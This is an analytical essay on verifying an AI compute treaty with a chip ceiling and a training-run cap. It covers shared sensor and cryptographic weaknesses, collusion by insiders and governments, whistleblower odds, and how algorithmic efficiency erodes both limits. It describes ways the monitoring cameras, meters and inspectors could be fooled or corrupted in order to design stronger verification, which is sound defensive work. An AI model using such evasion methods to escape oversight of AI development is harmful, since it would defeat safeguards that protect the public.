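*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a variant in which a separate "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. Engineers could protect one small processor more easily than a whole AI chip, but it would also be a single point of failure. Some of these designs include location checks, which would make both limits depend on that processor.

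A power meter and a network tap from different makers have much less in common. The meter measures electric current, the tap copies network data, and neither relies on the AI chip to report accurately. An operator would have to disguise both the power use and the traffic of a run to hide it from both devices.

A meter and a tap would not be enough to make the two limits independent, however, because both mainly help enforce the run cap. Inspectors would also need evidence of the number of chips, such as a physical count, that does not depend on the chips' own reports or on the devices that monitor their use.

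Even a chip count can share a weakness with the monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart would install security cameras to make sure that declared chips don't leave the site. Baker and colleagues would also use cameras to detect tampering with other verification equipment. If an opponent could feed false images into the camera system, they might be able to remove chips and alter the meter that should have recorded their use. The cameras would then fail the IAEA's test for dual safeguards, which requires that the two safeguards not be vulnerable to the same method of tampering.

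Both limits could also depend on the same computers to analyse evidence. Inspectors may need trusted machines to examine network samples, interpret power readings and re-run declared work. If those machines also held the chip register, one compromised operating system could corrupt the evidence for both limits, even if the limits used very different sensors.

### Shared software and cryptography

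Flaws in security hardware are common. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's Confidential Computing and related technologies. They also describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module in 2020. The module, which protects keys, had a high security certification at the time.

A weakness in a cryptographic method could affect more devices than a flaw in one product, because many devices from unrelated makers use the same methods to sign and encrypt messages. Buying from several suppliers gives no protection if a method they share fails.

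Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the American standards institute NIST, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

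The companies named no algorithm and did not publish their methods, so their announcement gives no reason to think that any proposed verification scheme is broken, or that the chips and sensors described here use an affected algorithm. It does show that AI can help find weaknesses in cryptography that people already rely on. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so a government with capable models of its own might do the same and keep it secret.

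A treaty designer needs to know how quickly devices could switch to a different cryptographic method. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. An inspectorate would find it much harder to switch millions of sealed devices in foreign data centres, and could not switch those with the method fixed in hardware.

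### Separating the evidence

A designer can reduce these shared weaknesses by giving each limit its own main source of evidence. Inspectors could enforce the stock ceiling with physical counts, seals and serial-number checks, and the run cap with power sensors, network taps and re-runs of declared work. Reports from the chips would still be useful for both, but an assessor should not count them as independent support for either.

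Using different makers helps only if inspectors can trust what each one built. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping designs simple and open, physically scanning the finished devices, and completely dismantling a random sample. Cankaya and colleagues reduce the need for trust with a gateway in which each side supplies its own processors and uses optical splitters to watch the other's output, so neither has to rely on a processor the other controls. Cankaya and colleagues still assume that someone guards the building against secret connections.

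These precautions would be expensive on a large scale, because putting a sensor on every chip would mean making and installing millions of them. Using one sensor per rack would be much cheaper but less precise, which would matter most under a low run cap.

Different organisations should also hold the keys for chip locations and work records, so that one theft does not compromise both. Using different mathematical methods for the two would limit the damage from a discovery like the one in December 2026. Keeping two keys inside the same chip would give less protection, since a flaw in its firmware might expose both. Designers also need a way to cancel stolen keys and replace outdated methods, and that update system has to be secure, because anyone who controlled it could alter every device at once.

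This separation offers little assurance until outsiders have tried to defeat it. Hardware security researchers told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading laboratories to attack their products. Intel's own staff found all 21 of the hardware vulnerabilities it reported for 2024. Even companies that reward outsiders for finding flaws seldom pay more than $100,000, which is little compared with what a government might spend to defeat a treaty. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects first, then attacks by world-class testers, and only then mass production. Otherwise, manufacturers could build the same unfixable flaw into every device before anyone had looked for it.

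## Checking whether the same people could defeat both limits

Devices with no parts in common can still give false results at the same time if the same people install them, guard them and report the readings. A stock ceiling requires an honest count of chips, and a run cap an honest account of what the chips did. Whether one conspiracy could corrupt both depends mainly on who is cheating.

### Employees, firms and governments

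Suppose a few employees act against their own firm. A warehouse manager might sell chips and falsify the inventory, or an engineer might use idle chips for an unauthorised training run. These people usually work in different departments, and the firm wants to catch them. The two limits therefore fail almost independently, unless one administrator can edit the records of both chips and training runs.

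If the firm itself is deceiving its government, its managers can order both departments to lie, and everything inspectors learn from the firm may be false. The government can still check customs entries, tax returns and electricity bills, and it can compel employees to testify. It may therefore catch a firm whose paperwork looks correct, as American prosecutors say they did in the smuggling cases.

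A government that decides to cheat can direct the firm, the customs service, the police and its national inspectors, so a single decision can falsify both the chip count and the account of what the chips did. Putting the two national inspectorates in different ministries would not help, because both would still answer to the same leaders.

| Who is cheating | Who is trying to catch them | Do both limits fail together? |
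|---|---|---|
| A few employees | The firm, its government, foreign inspectors | Unlikely, unless one person controls both sets of records |
| A firm | Its government, foreign inspectors | The firm's own records do, but customs, tax and police evidence may survive |
| A government | Foreign inspectors, foreign intelligence services | Yes, wherever both limits rely on national staff |

A cheating government does not control every witness to its chip imports, because they involve foreign factories and shippers. A training run on chips already in the country may involve no foreigners. There can therefore be some evidence of stock-ceiling violations that is missing for run-cap violations, but only about chips that arrive after the agreement starts.

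### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

The three layers based on people in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* all rely on how hard it is to keep a large group quiet. In a whistleblower programme, employees deliberately report violations. A cheating government might watch their phones and computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that the treaty require relevant staff to regularly visit a building the inspectors control. If every visit lasted equally long, nobody could tell from the timing who had talked.

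During a visit, employees could check what their employer had declared about their own work, on a screen that the employer's representative can't see. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that the declared training run was not the one they had worked on. The programme could also offer money or asylum to employees who report violations. The SEC, the American financial regulator, reported awarding $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023.

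Interviews can reveal violations that employees are trying to hide, for example when their stories conflict. Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other country's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start quickly, but Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. They doubt that incentives would necessarily overcome a determined effort to select loyal staff and restrict what each person knows. Interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie.

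Hiding chips generally involves more witnesses than carrying out an undeclared run at a known site. According to Baker and colleagues, the run would be known to AI researchers, the officials who ordered it, the staff who manage the cluster and anyone who tampered with the monitoring. A hidden site would also be known to builders, guards, maintenance workers, suppliers and finance staff. But the researchers and officials most closely involved may know about both violations, so any one of them could expose both, and if they all stay silent, both are harder to detect.

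### The chance that nobody talks

A simple model gives the chance that a secret holds. If n people know about a violation, and each has a probability q of reporting it, independently of the others, then

P(no one reports) = (1 − q)^n

If each person has a 2% chance of speaking up (q), the chance that everyone stays quiet is 13% for 100 people and 1.8% for 200. Large AI projects involve at least that many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. With the same q, the chance that all 287 GPT-4 contributors stay quiet is 0.3%.

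The model is misleading if everyone faces the same threat. Suppose that in one project out of four, the government frightens its staff so much that nobody will report anything. In the other three, each person has a 2.67% chance of reporting, so the average is still 2%.

| People who know | Chance of silence if all decide separately | Chance of silence if one project in four silences everyone |
|---|---|---|
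| 30 | 55% | 58% |
| 100 | 13% | 30% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 25% |
| 1,000 | About 2 in a billion | 25% |

With a shared threat, the chance of silence never falls below 25%, however many people know. Selecting staff for loyalty has a similar effect, because it lowers q for the whole group. A government can also reduce n by telling most workers a cover story, and automation may reduce it further. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but acknowledge that people could remove that behaviour.

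The chance that someone reports also grows with time. If each person has a 2% chance of reporting within a year, 200 people have about a 33% chance of all keeping quiet through a hundred-day training run. Building a secret site first would give them longer to talk, which is another reason to expect whistleblowers to help more with hidden chips than with runs on declared ones.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

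The Soviet Union is the most relevant historical test because it hid a very large violation of an arms-control treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, banned developing and producing such weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that American and Soviet negotiators had removed on-site verification from the British draft. Soviet leaders had approved a massive expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the convention was signed.

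Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with 52 sites. Davis (*Nuclear blindness*, 1999) estimates that the Biopreparat system employed at least 50,000 people at its height and the Defence Ministry's own facilities another 15,000. Legitimate civilian work never made up much more than 15% of activity at any Biopreparat site.

The organisers told different people different cover stories. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), outsiders heard that an institute did civilian research, many employees heard that it worked on defence against biological weapons, and only those with a special clearance officially knew about the offensive work. At Vector, a virus research institute, 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran two departments inside each institute and controlled its records and communications.

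Former scientists also described KGB briefings at which officers told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that some of them thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. A government cheating on a compute agreement could similarly tell its engineers that a rival was conducting secret training runs. Those who believed it might all become less willing to report the cheating.

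In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, which gave foreign governments a warning. Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the official admission came thirteen years after the accident.

The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Leitenberg dates the defection to October, fourteen and a half years after the treaty came into force, while Zilinskas dates it to March. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the programme Pasechnik revealed was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and supplied more details.

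One defector among 65,000 people over fourteen and a half years is a rate of 0.0015%. That understates how likely informed people were to defect, because most of the staff were not supposed to know what the work was for. If the share with clearance was the same everywhere as at Vector, about 460 people officially knew, and the rate among them was 0.2%. At that rate, 200 informed people would have about a 65% chance of keeping a secret for the same period. One case can't establish a reliable rate. More people probably guessed the truth, as Igor Domaradski, a senior Biopreparat scientist, remarked that only someone very naive could have missed the purpose. If more people knew, the rate was even lower, so 2% looks far too optimistic for a state that watches its staff this closely.

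Exposure did not end the programme quickly. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when American and British leaders or officials pressed the Soviet government to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents prove he knew. Foreign specialists first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the violation in 1992. Russia promised access to the Defence Ministry's laboratories, but the talks collapsed in 1996, and the three main ones were still closed to outsiders in 2014. A government trying to finish a forbidden training run might need to deny it for only a few months.

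Soviet leaders did not always control the deception. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, and according to the University of Maryland slides, Yeltsin complained that officials kept his deputies from learning what was happening. An agency can therefore deceive its own government as well as foreign inspectors, so a leader's sincere promise may not show that the country is complying.

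A compute agreement could do better than the 1972 convention, which had no inspectors and no protected way to report. A Soviet scientist who wanted to talk safely had to leave the country. But a forbidden training run might need only a few hundred people, or fewer with automation, so a government would have far fewer people to keep quiet than the Soviet Union did.

### When more inspectors make things worse

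A treaty body might respond to these dangers by hiring more inspectors. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan questioned similar plans to add guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001, arguing that extra people can reduce security in three ways. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces his main examples.

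An added component may disable all the others. Sagan's example is a jet aircraft on which 40% of engine failures destroy the remaining engines, perhaps through fire. If each engine failed on 1% of flights, an exaggerated rate, the plane would lose all power on 1% of flights with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

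A guard who secretly works for the attackers can be as destructive as the burning engine. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Sagan and Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher, warn managers never to assume that staff are too loyal to turn. They cite a principal bodyguard who in 2011 killed the man he was protecting, after working with the family for seven years. Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds* reports Sagan's point that such betrayals are unlikely on any given day but likely over a long period. A daily chance of one in 10,000, for instance, adds up to about 31% over ten years.

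People may also shirk because they expect colleagues to catch what they miss. Engines can't do this, but a chip inspector who knows that another team examines training logs might be less thorough when a cabinet looks suspicious.

Sagan's other concern is that people take more risks when they think they have a backup. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather might stop a rubber O-ring from sealing a joint in the booster rocket. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer withdrew their support for a delay after an official reminded them that there was a second, backup ring. The cold impaired both rings. Sagan sees this as overconfidence in redundancy, while Diane Vaughan, who also studied the disaster, emphasised how NASA's rules and engineering culture had made known risks seem acceptable. Treaty negotiators could repeat the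 managers' mistake by accepting a looser run cap because they trust the stock ceiling as a backup.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had shown how extra guards might backfire, but not that they usually do. In Sagan's numerical example of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn instead multiplied individual effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard, and the team's effectiveness no longer collapsed. With a multiplier of 0.95, the team became almost 100% effective. Nobody had public data to show which assumption was right.

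Bunn also pointed out that a larger force can require two people for every critical task, so that no insider acts alone. Russia's guards for nuclear weapons use three. But he warned that hasty hiring can weaken background checks, and recommended gathering evidence from mock break-ins. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found support for two. Insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the problem worse, but overconfidence alone did not make extra guards backfire.

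Bunn's reply is convincing for a site whose guards are mostly loyal, but much less so if a government commands the whole inspectorate, because every new national inspector would receive the same orders.

### Separating the people who check

Using different inspectors for chips and training runs mainly protects against individual traitors. Suppose each inspector has a one-in-a-thousand chance of secretly working for the cheater. A combined team of 200 has an 18% chance of including at least one traitor, who might be able to help the cheater evade both limits. If two teams of 100 have no access to each other's systems, the chance that both include a traitor is 0.9%. An intelligence service would try to recruit someone in each team, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

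Separate teams help against a cheating government only if it does not control both. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent, since some IAEA agreements also include regional bodies, such as the joint nuclear accounting agency of Argentina and Brazil. A compute agreement could likewise have an international agency check one limit and inspectors from rival countries check the other. Foreign inspectors are harder for the host government to threaten, but it could still bribe them or restrict what they see. In 1991, Soviet officials lied to visiting teams about what the teams were looking at, and Russian negotiators later delayed visits to military sites by demanding detailed rules and definitions first.

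Negotiating the use of foreign staff may also be difficult. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) conclude in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that finding arrangements both countries can accept will require more research and testing.

A two-signature rule is easier to add to an existing system. MIRI's draft already requires both American and Chinese inspectors to approve mid-sized training runs. The same rule could apply when someone removes a chip from the register or resets a sensor. Two officials from one government would stop a lone insider, but protecting against a state requires signatures from different governments. Either government could then delay legitimate work by refusing to sign.

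Inspectors and operators may also share equipment, for instance when a data centre's own security cameras provide evidence for the treaty body. The IAEA generally authenticates the data and reaches its own conclusions rather than taking the operator's word. Baker and colleagues describe precautions in which inspectors use tamper-evident devices and read the logs on site while the owner watches, and the owner may check a random sample of devices for unauthorised functions. If both inspectorates needed the same camera, each could receive its own signed copy of the recording. Neither team could then alter the other's evidence, though a fault in the camera would still mislead both.

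If the two teams were completely separate, both would miss some violations. Suppose the chip inspectors count 10,000 H100s at a site that is allowed to have them, while the run inspectors receive convincing records of all the work done by 9,000 of them. Each team's evidence would look complete, and the teams would have to compare their figures to discover that 1,000 chips are missing from the training records. Those chips could reach MIRI's 10^24 FLOP cap in about twelve days.

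A small joint unit could compare read-only copies of the two sets of records, while each team kept its originals. Someone who corrupted that unit could hide a discrepancy but could not rewrite the evidence behind it, so a later review might still find the problem. The comparisons would have to be frequent, because a quarterly check would come too late to stop a twelve-day run. But daily contact would give a recruited inspector in one team more chances to learn how the other works.

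## Checking how cheaper training weakens both limits

Even if everyone complied and inspectors counted every chip and operation correctly, both limits would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A run cap that rules out dangerous models today may permit them in a few years, and a cluster that is now too small to train one may become large enough.

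### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves when researchers find better network designs, training procedures or data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho uses it to define effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training FLOP

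If new methods need a third as much computation as old ones, a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the old standard. A treaty's limits apply to actual operations, but a model's danger depends more on effective compute.

The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a formula to test results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, errors fall as models and their training data grow, and each passing year has the same effect as making both larger. The computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is close to a threefold reduction each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

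MIRI used the threefold figure when choosing its thresholds but warned that more recent data suggested a much faster trend. The 2024 study covered only pre-training, and its data end before developers began training models to reason at length.

### Why newer estimates disagree

Several later estimates are higher. Ho now puts the rate at about tenfold a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale, gives a main estimate of about sixfold a year.

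Aaron Scher, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement, found even higher rates in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Using models from 2023 to 2025, he plotted the smallest training run that had reached each of several capability levels by each date. The computation needed fell by a median of sixteenfold a year, and by nearly sixtyfold in his weighted average. In one of his examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed an Alibaba model that was seven and a half months older and had used about ten times as much training computation. The newer model took about 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap, while the older one would have exceeded it. Part of that gain came from letting the newer model reason for longer when answering, which a count of training operations leaves out.

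Scher's results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that this spread makes the method unreliable. He also attributed the high average to a few unusually wasteful models, but withdrew that objection after Scher removed them and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Both agreed that threefold is too low for what Scher measured.

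He measured catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match an existing model more cheaply. Progress at the frontier may be slower, because nobody there has a stronger model to copy. The catch-up rate matters for a treaty meant to keep today's best capabilities scarce. MIRI's draft is mainly meant to prevent systems more capable than any that exist, so the frontier rate is more relevant to it.

Experiments on small models give much lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

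Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the larger models of 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, both of which help large runs more than small ones. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only twentyfold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

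If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from developers building ever larger models, which got more out of the same few inventions. A treaty that froze the size of training runs would stop that part of the progress. They also point out that the choice of baseline can create or remove a trend. One recent improvement to transformers shows rapid growth in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but none when compared with an ordinary transformer.

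Their largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, though, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They also ran no experiments on data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested both data and model designs by training combinations of the two from different years, using public datasets and up to 10^19 FLOP. From 2019 to 2025, better data cut the computation needed twelvefold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The combined rate was 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of data matters less for large models.

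*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate from another kind of evidence, the falling price of running openly available models. After adjustment for cheaper hardware, the price of reaching a given score on a test of graduate-level science fell 3.2-fold a year. Threefold a year therefore remains a reasonable working figure, but a treaty designer should plan for anything from about 1.6-fold to tenfold.

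### The erosion in numbers

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would take g^t times as much computation today. To keep the permitted capability constant, the treaty body would have to divide the cap by g^t.

If training efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in three years would be as good as one of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, a 27-fold gain. To stay as strict as they are now, MIRI's cap would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and the limit of 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100. The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

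| Reduction per year | Today's equivalent of a 10^24 FLOP run after three years | Run cap needed to hold capability constant | Chip limit needed, in H100s | Time for 16 H100s to match today's 10^24 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 4.1 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.9 | 178 days |
| 2.1-fold | 9.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.7 | 79 days |
| 3-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 27 days |
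| 10-fold | 10^27 | 10^21 | 0.016 | 18 hours |

When training a given model takes less computation, both limits weaken by the same factor, because both are stated in computation. Using different records, devices and staff for the two limits would not prevent this. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that dangerous models become trainable both below the threshold in monitored data centres and on clusters too small to monitor. He thinks controlling AI through computing hardware would probably become infeasible if progress continued until one consumer graphics chip was enough to train such a model.

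The limits may still fail at different times. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today and that requirement falls threefold a year. It would drop below MIRI's cap after 4.2 years. Sixteen H100s perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so if nobody can keep a secret run going for longer than a year, the cluster limit would hold for 4.8 years, about seven months longer than the cap.

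*A Narrow Path* leaves a wider gap between its limits, because a hundred-day run at its maximum permitted speed uses less than a tenth of its cap. After the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls below the cap, it would take another 2.2 years before anyone could train one within a hundred days at the permitted speed. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, that delay shrinks to about 13 months. If neither threshold changes, having two limits only delays the failure.

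### Faster and cheaper chips

Improvements in hardware are less of a problem if the treaty counts capacity rather than chips. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares a Google TPU v3 device from 2019, rated at 420 trillion operations per second, with an H100, rated at 1,979 trillion. A ceiling on the number of devices would have allowed 4.7 times as much computing power after that change. If hardware kept improving at that pace and algorithms improved threefold a year, such a ceiling would weaken by a factor of nearly 70 in three years, compared with 27 from algorithmic progress alone.

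A ceiling stated in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents avoids this extra weakening, as does a run cap stated in FLOP. Hardware progress therefore affects the two limits differently, while algorithmic progress affects both in the same way.

Falling prices still make a ceiling harder to enforce. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, the price of capacity equal to 16 H100s would fall from around $500,000 in mid-2025 to about $150,000 three years later, and more private individuals might cross MIRI's line by accident.

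### Learning from models that already exist

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, giving it much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the computation. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training computation. If a modern model could be distilled with the same savings in computation, a run of 10^24 FLOP could nearly match a larger model trained with 3.3 × 10^25. That gain would be larger than the gain from three years of progress at threefold per year, and developers could use it as soon as the treaty took effect.

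That ratio may not hold for modern models, since BERT was small and had a narrower range of uses. Epoch AI notes that distillation also can't take a developer beyond the best available teacher. Under a lasting halt, it would therefore mostly help developers who are behind catch up.

MIRI's draft lets people keep using models from before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so many models could serve as teachers. Aguirre's accounting rule adds the teacher's computation to the student's total, which would put most such students over a low cap. But that rule helps only the run cap. A model trained on a hidden cluster can also learn from a public model, and a limit on chips has no equivalent correction because the teacher's computation took place years earlier on someone else's hardware.

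Developers can restrict access to models whose parameters they have not published. For example, Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to its Claude models. Once a model's parameters are public, nobody can restrict access to it.

### Does a limit on chips slow the research?

Researchers usually test ideas for better algorithms by training models, so a tight ceiling on chips might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens both limits. A run cap would slow this progress less, because it permits any number of small experiments.

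*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many of the 36 would have been possible under various restrictions.

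About half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied could have been developed under a cap on total operations equal to the training of GPT-2, a 2019 model that took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. About half could also have been developed under a limit of eight H100s. The experiments for the original transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight older chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Barnett concludes that caps on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

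The two kinds of cap block different discoveries. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no operations, because their inventors only had to show that a known calculation could run more efficiently. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides the memory needed for training among many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A hardware limit could have prevented that test even if a cap on operations allowed it.

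Barnett's cap on operations is also much stricter than a treaty's run cap. His would limit everything a researcher or company computes over a period, for example to 10^21 FLOP a month, whereas a run cap applies to each model separately. Under MIRI's rules, runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval, so every experiment behind the transformer would have been unrestricted. Sixteen H100s could perform about 12,000 times as much computation in a year as those experiments used. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a run of just under 10^22 FLOP every 100 seconds, and MIRI's draft does not limit how many such data centres a country has.

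Barnett's figures could understate or overstate the importance of chips. He counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts, later large-scale tests and the work of closed laboratories such as OpenAI. Including these would make chips look more important. But the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to use fewer. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and concentrate on ideas that take little compute to test.

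The computation behind new discoveries was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median innovation in 2028, excluding those that use almost no operations, would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. A group with 16 H100s would then need two years to make one discovery. Researchers may be using more computation partly because they have more of it, rather than because they need it, but the trend suggests that a ceiling could slow research more in future than it would have in the past.

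Other evidence is just as divided. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace computation with more research labour in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* In their main model, labour is a good substitute, so a shortage of chips would matter little. In an alternative model, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, labour is almost no substitute. They had limited data on wages and research computing, and the choice between the models depends on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones.

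Small tests often fail to show which innovations will work at large scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues say that the most valuable inventions may look unimpressive in small tests, so limits on computation could keep researchers from recognising them.

This protects a high cap better than a low one. Methods for a run of 10^27 FLOP have to work at that scale, so someone planning such a run may have to test them on very large models first. Someone who wants to get more out of a run just below 10^24 FLOP can test on far fewer chips, because the methods only need to work at 10^24.

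Competitors in the NanoGPT speedrun, who try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, have made steady progress using only eight H100s, half of what MIRI would allow outside monitored sites. Combining their records with the history of GPT-2, Gundlach finds that the computation needed fell about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The methods produced similar gains on a model twelve times larger, although the competition's founder expects that some of the tricks won't scale.

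AI systems may also get more out of each experiment. *TasteVal* (2026) gave AI systems and human experts research tasks with a budget of 40 chip-hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used its computation about 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts did (95% interval 1.15 to 4.4), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. Sixteen chips running all year could supply about 3,500 budgets of that size. The AI systems were still worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant, and one of them rarely repeated an experiment to check it.

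A tight ceiling would probably slow the erosion without stopping it. If it reduced the rate from threefold to twofold a year, the factor after three years would be 8 instead of 27, and the run cap would have to fall to 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP rather than 3.7 × 10^22. That helps, but it also makes the run cap depend partly on the ceiling. If a government breaks the ceiling by hiding chips, it can use them for research as well as for training. Its researchers might then find methods that make even runs below the cap dangerous. The run cap would therefore be more likely to fail, even at sites where inspectors count every operation correctly.

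### Lowering the thresholds

The simplest remedy is to lower both limits on a schedule. MIRI's draft already allows the thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect. If the limits fell threefold a year, a limit of 16 H100s would reach one chip after two and a half years. From then on, inspectors would have to account for every AI chip. The 10^24 FLOP cap would take 4.2 years to fall to 10^22 FLOP, the level MIRI chose so as not to catch hobbyists and ordinary users.

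Lower limits are also harder to police, because smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a measure stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They add that very low thresholds would eventually make it feasible to build a secret chip factory, since a cheater would need fewer and simpler chips. Such a factory would still be easier to find than the small data centres inspectors would have to look for at the same threshold.

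A fixed schedule also requires negotiators to guess in advance how fast training efficiency will improve. If they planned for threefold a year and the true rate was tenfold, then after three years the permitted effective compute would be 37 times what they intended. If the true rate was 1.6-fold, the cap would by then be more than six times as strict as necessary, and developers would lose harmless uses.

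### Triggers based on tests

A treaty could instead set its limits by what models can do. MIRI calls this ideal in principle but rejects it because nobody can test a model until it is trained, and by then it may be too late. Barnett's 2026 paper explains that a few chips can then run a frontier model that may have taken 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train. The parameters of the largest open models also fit into about a terabyte, so a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

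Tests could still help adjust the thresholds. Each year, the treaty body could train a model of fixed size, well below the cap, with the best methods it knew of, and measure how much better it was than the previous year's. That would replace the guess in the schedule with a measurement. It would miss methods that a government kept secret, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, small test runs would understate the gains available to larger ones. Evaluators may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. The treaty body should therefore lower the thresholds by more than the measured gain.

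### Restricting the research

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues propose to slow this erosion by prohibiting research that advances AI toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, including work on decentralised training. For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they suggest a whitelist of algorithms that existed before the agreement. Developers could use these, and inspectors would flag anything newer. If these restrictions worked, they would protect both limits, and the thresholds could stay where they were.

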